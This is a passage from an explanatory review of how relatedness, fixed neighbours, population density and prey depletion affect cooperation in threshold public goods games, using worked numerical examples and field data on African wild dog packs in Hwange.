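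How relatives are spread over groups also matters. Suppose a patch of five bacteria grows from a single cell with probability r, and otherwise consists of random cells. A rare cooperator then succeeds with probability r whatever the threshold, so the tipping fraction disappears once r is above the cost of 0.2. This requirement is much easier to meet than 0.67 for a task that needs all five cells, but harder than 0.05 for a task that needs two, because a clone of five cooperators then has three more than it needs.

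Relatedness can be uneven within a pack of African wild dogs. *Do social groups prevent Allee effect related extinctions?* (Angulo, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2013) describes how a pack usually starts when a few littermates of one sex join littermates of the other sex from another pack. If three brothers join three sisters, each male has two full brothers and three unrelated females as companions, so his average relatedness to them is only 0.2. Suppose a hunt needs three dogs, which two brothers alone could not supply. If one of the three brothers carries a rare gene for taking part, there is a one in four chance that both of the others carry it too, so he gains 0.25 on average and loses 0.2.

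### A general rule for relatives

Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in spatially structured populations*, treat relatedness for any game with two actions. In their model, selection acts on an individual's own payoff plus κ (kappa) times the total payoff of the others in the group. They call κ scaled relatedness.

In a threshold game, a contributor who completes the required number gains 1 and gives 1 to each of the n − 1 others. The gain from contributing therefore becomes

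(1 + κ(n − 1)) × pivot probability − c

Relatedness thus has the same effect as dividing the cost by 1 + κ(n − 1), so every result for random groups still holds with this lower effective cost. In the example, a κ of 0.5 reduces the effective cost from 0.2 to 0.067, which lowers the tipping fraction to 0.12 and raises the stable share to 0.88. At this κ, cooperation can persist until the actual cost reaches 1.125, which is more than the contributor could ever get back. If κ is 1, the stable share is 0.91, which is also the share that gives a random-group population its highest average payoff.

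Under this formula, the tipping fraction is lower but never disappears when the threshold is above 1, because the pivot probability is zero when nobody contributes. In the earlier calculation, it disappeared at a relatedness of 0.21. The results differ because Peña and colleagues let each individual contribute with some probability, and consider only mutants that change this probability slightly. Take a mutant clone of five cells that each contribute 1 per cent of the time, among cells that never do. The chance that three of them contribute together is about 1 in 100,000, so the clone gains almost nothing and still loses fitness by contributing. In a clonal group, a mutant has to contribute more than about 16 per cent of the time to gain more than it loses.

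Whether relatedness removes the barrier therefore depends on how much behaviour changes at once. A mutation that switches an enzyme gene fully on can get past the tipping fraction, but selection on small increases cannot.

Scaled relatedness also takes account of competition between relatives. Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2014), in *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*, give a formula for a population of groups that exchange migrants:

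κ = 2s(1 − m) / (N(2 − m(1 − s)) + 2(1 − m)s)

N is the number of adults in a group, s is the chance an adult survives to the next breeding season, and m is the share of offspring that leave. If N = 5, s = 0.9 and m = 0.1, then κ is 0.14 and the tipping fraction falls from 0.24 to 0.18.

If all adults die after breeding, κ is zero. Group members are still close relatives. With the same migration, two of them would have the same strategy through recent shared ancestry with probability 0.46. But the extra offspring that a contributor gives its relatives compete with one another for the same five places, which exactly cancels the advantage of helping relatives. So biologists who find high relatedness in a group of cells or animals also need to know where the young compete.

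Relatedness helps less when only contributors share the benefit, as in a hunt where only hunters eat. The third hunter then benefits two others instead of four. In the example, a κ of 0.5 lowers the tipping fraction from 0.21 to 0.15 if only hunters eat, and from 0.24 to 0.12 if everyone does. But hunting is still easier to sustain when only hunters eat, because nobody can free ride.

### Fixed neighbours

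Relatedness sums up in one number what happens when offspring stay near their parents, but other studies simulate the neighbours themselves. In *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki and Perc (2010) placed between 10,000 and a million players on grids. In the simplest version, each player forms a group with its four nearest neighbours and also joins the groups centred on each of them. A cooperator pays the cost in every group, and each group succeeds or fails separately. A randomly chosen player then tries to pass its strategy to a neighbour, and usually succeeds if its total payoff is higher.

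Cooperators did best at an intermediate threshold. Szolnoki and Perc explain this by dividing them into active cooperators, whose group reaches the threshold, and inactive ones, whose group does not. They illustrate it with groups of 25, a benefit 15 times the cost, and a population that starts half cooperators and half defectors, placed at random:

- With a threshold of 2, almost all cooperators were active. Since they gained little from having more cooperators nearby, they stayed scattered among a majority of defectors.
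- With a threshold of 17, the inactive cooperators soon died out, but patches of active ones survived and spread until most of the population cooperated.
- With a threshold of 22, there were hardly any active cooperators at the start, and cooperation disappeared within about 100 rounds.

Much of this is due to the starting mix. When half the players cooperate, about 5 per cent of random groups of 25 contain at least 17 cooperators, but fewer than 1 in 10,000 contain at least 22. A cluster that only just reaches a high threshold also fails as soon as a defector replaces one of its cooperators.

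Random groups with the same payoffs and starting share of cooperators also produce the most cooperation at an intermediate threshold. Under the replicator equation, the stable share of cooperators rises with the threshold, reaching 75 per cent at a threshold of 16. At 17, the tipping fraction is 53 per cent, so a population that starts at 50 per cent loses cooperation. The grid made a difference at 17, where cooperation survived because a few successful clusters could grow even though the population as a whole was below the tipping fraction.

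Fixed neighbours can also make cooperation harder. Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs*, simulated threshold games among 300 individuals on several kinds of network, mostly with a threshold of two. On most networks, cooperation could not persist at costs as high as it could under random mixing. The effect was strongest when an individual's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. Individuals in such networks behaved as if they belonged to a much smaller, well-mixed population.

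Mikkelsen and Bach attribute this to chance. In a stable mix, the number of cooperators varies between groups, and this variation can happen to push the population below the tipping fraction. Chance can't restore cooperation in a population of defectors, because every group is the same. This is a good explanation for costs just below the limit, where the tipping fraction and the stable share are close together.

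Their individuals also learn differently from those on the grid. Each adjusts its own probability of contributing by comparing the earnings of the cooperators and defectors it has met. It never copies a neighbour's strategy, so successful clusters can't spread that way. Károlyi and Scheuring note that the comparison also often involves members of the same or overlapping groups, which favours defectors. Mikkelsen and Bach still found lower cooperation when they repeated part of their study with random errors in learning, but the errors changed how accurately individuals learned rather than whom they learned from.

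Llabrés and colleagues put their games for two and three players, which have no threshold, on a network where each individual takes part in several groups. When every individual belonged to the same number of groups, the results were almost the same as in a well-mixed population. They warn that this is a consequence of the update rule, in which an individual compares its payoff with that of one member of one of its groups. They mention a study by Sheng and colleagues in which an individual dies and others replace it, and there overlapping groups did promote cooperation.

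By contrast, cooperation spread at lower benefits in uneven networks, where a few individuals belonged to many groups and most belonged to few. When only 5 per cent of the population cooperated at first, cooperation spread much more easily if those cooperators were the best-connected individuals than if they were the least connected. These results depend partly on the assumption that payoffs add up over all groups, so that an individual in many successful groups earns more and others copy it more often. That assumption might suit people who belong to several associations, but it fits a wild dog that hunts with a single pack less well.

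In *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) list "who imitates whom" among the questions that anyone building such a model must answer. They say most research on public goods games in structured populations has at best an indirect connection to particular experiments. In a yeast colony, who imitates whom would depend on how fast sugar spreads compared with how fast cells divide, and on where daughter cells end up. Without measurements of these, a simulation can show that neighbours could help or harm cooperation, but not which they do in a particular colony.

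### Thinner populations

Károlyi and Scheuring modelled a partly empty habitat with a fixed number of places, where a higher death rate leaves more of them vacant. Each group consists of a fixed number of randomly chosen places, so an empty place contributes nothing, just as a defector does.

In the example with five places and a threshold of three, cooperators are stable when they fill 76 per cent of all places, and they need at least 24 per cent to persist. Dividing these figures by the share of occupied places gives the cooperators' share of the living population:

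| Places occupied | Tipping fraction among the living | Stable share among the living |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 1 |
| 20% | cooperation cannot persist | none |

As the population thins, free riders disappear first, and then cooperation collapses abruptly. Károlyi and Scheuring suggest that microbiologists could test this by thinning cultures, and that a rise in secretion might be an early warning of its loss. In the table, however, this rise occurs only in populations that already have enough cooperators, because the tipping fraction also rises.

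Density in this model depends only on the death rate. Groups that fail do not leave fewer offspring in the habitat, so there is no feedback from group success to density. Károlyi and Scheuring describe an earlier model of the linear public goods game, by Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, that includes this feedback. In that model, the population shrinks and groups become smaller when defectors spread. Once groups are smaller than the multiplication factor, cooperators recover, and the population may recover too.

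In a threshold game, the same feedback can wipe out a population, because a group of two cannot meet a threshold of three. Suppose that groups again have five places, and that a population keeps up its numbers only if at least half of its members are in successful groups. If everyone cooperates, at least 39 per cent of the places must be occupied. If only 76 per cent of the population cooperate, at least 57 per cent must be occupied. Below that minimum, more groups fail, numbers fall further, and the population dies out. Free riders therefore make the population more vulnerable to a bad year, even if they hardly affect it when it is dense. Ecologists call it an Allee effect when individuals do worse because there are fewer of them.

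Schnell, Schimmelpfennig and Muthukrishna (2021), in *The Size of the Stag Determines the Level of Cooperation*, model how cooperation and population size affect each other. Their stag hunt model of human societies offers stags of different sizes, and larger ones need more cooperators. A bigger stag allows the population to grow, which brings the next threshold within reach but also increases competition for the stag. When the next threshold is out of reach, individuals avoid the burden of cooperating and settle for a smaller stag. If the population shrinks, it loses access to stags it used to catch.

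### Hunters that thin out their prey

Successful groups can also undermine cooperation by using up the prey. In *Cultural transmission, competition for prey, and the evolution of cooperative hunting*, Borofsky, Feldman and Ram (2022) model predators that hunt either small prey alone or large prey in pairs. A cooperative hunter that meets a solitary one catches nothing, so the threshold is two cooperators in a group of two. Both kinds of prey become scarcer as more predators hunt them.

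Suppose that half of a large animal is worth 1.5 and a whole small animal is worth 1 when both are plentiful. If hunting did not reduce the prey, cooperative hunting would spread once two thirds of the predators did it. Now suppose that the number of small prey falls by 80 per cent when all predators hunt it, and the number of large prey by 40 per cent. Cooperative hunting then spreads once 31 per cent of the predators do it, because solitary hunters have little left to eat. It stabilises at 89 per cent instead of taking over completely, because the large prey becomes scarce and the small prey recovers.

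A single cooperative hunter still fails in this version unless the small prey is gone altogether. Borofsky and colleagues therefore add learning between peers. When two predators of different kinds meet, one may adopt the other's way of hunting before they set out. This makes partners more alike, much as relatedness does, without itself changing how common cooperative hunting is overall. In the example, cooperative hunting spreads from a single pair if the chance of learning is above 13 per cent. Borofsky and colleagues point out that Packer and Ruttan, in their earlier model of group hunting, examined which strategies are stable, but not whether a rare strategy could become common enough to be stable.

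The hunters in this model can reduce the number of large prey but never exterminate them, because both kinds of prey recover whenever they are rare. The number of hunters is also fixed, so a shortage of prey changes how they hunt but not how many survive. Borofsky and colleagues note that prey might die out if successful hunters multiplied. They mention a possible example of lost prey in Arabian wolves, which hunt in groups of only two to four where large prey has disappeared and there is rubbish to scavenge.

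### Small packs of wild dogs

Field data on wild dogs can be used to test the idea that small groups fail and cause the population to decline. Angulo and colleagues followed 20 packs in and around Hwange National Park in Zimbabwe from 1989 to 2002. Sixteen died out, two split up and two remained at the end.

Packs grew on average if they had at least about four members, and fastest with about ten. According to the curve that the researchers fitted to annual growth, a pack of three adults and yearlings shrinks by about a fifth in a year, while a pack of ten grows by almost half. Litters had about four more pups for every ten additional dogs in the pack, and pups survived best in packs of about 12.

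A pack replaces itself at a size of four dogs, but a hunt may require a different number. Larger packs also have more helpers to guard and feed pups. The survival of adults and yearlings did not depend on pack size. The analysis left out packs that died out before the end of a year, so the smallest packs probably do worse than its results suggest. Larger packs lasted longer, but this is harder to interpret because a pack that survives for many years has more time to grow.

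Most packs died out, but the population persisted, varying between 7 and 53 dogs. Its growth rate was not significantly related to its size. Small and large packs existed side by side whether the population was large or small. When a pack disappeared, neighbouring packs took over its territory or dispersing dogs founded a new pack there. Dispersers from larger packs survived better.

Angulo and colleagues conclude that separate packs protect the population, because the failure of one does not make the others smaller. In the models with a single density, every failed group makes it harder for the others to find enough contributors. The dogs are closer to Boza and Számadó's model, in which groups replace one another, but larger packs in Hwange did not drive smaller ones from better territory.

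The evidence for no effect on the population is weaker than the evidence for an effect on packs, because it comes from only 12 year-to-year changes in one population (p = 0.12). Woodroffe also found no link between pack size and population size in Kenya, but Somers and colleagues found one in a fenced South African reserve where managers had introduced the packs.
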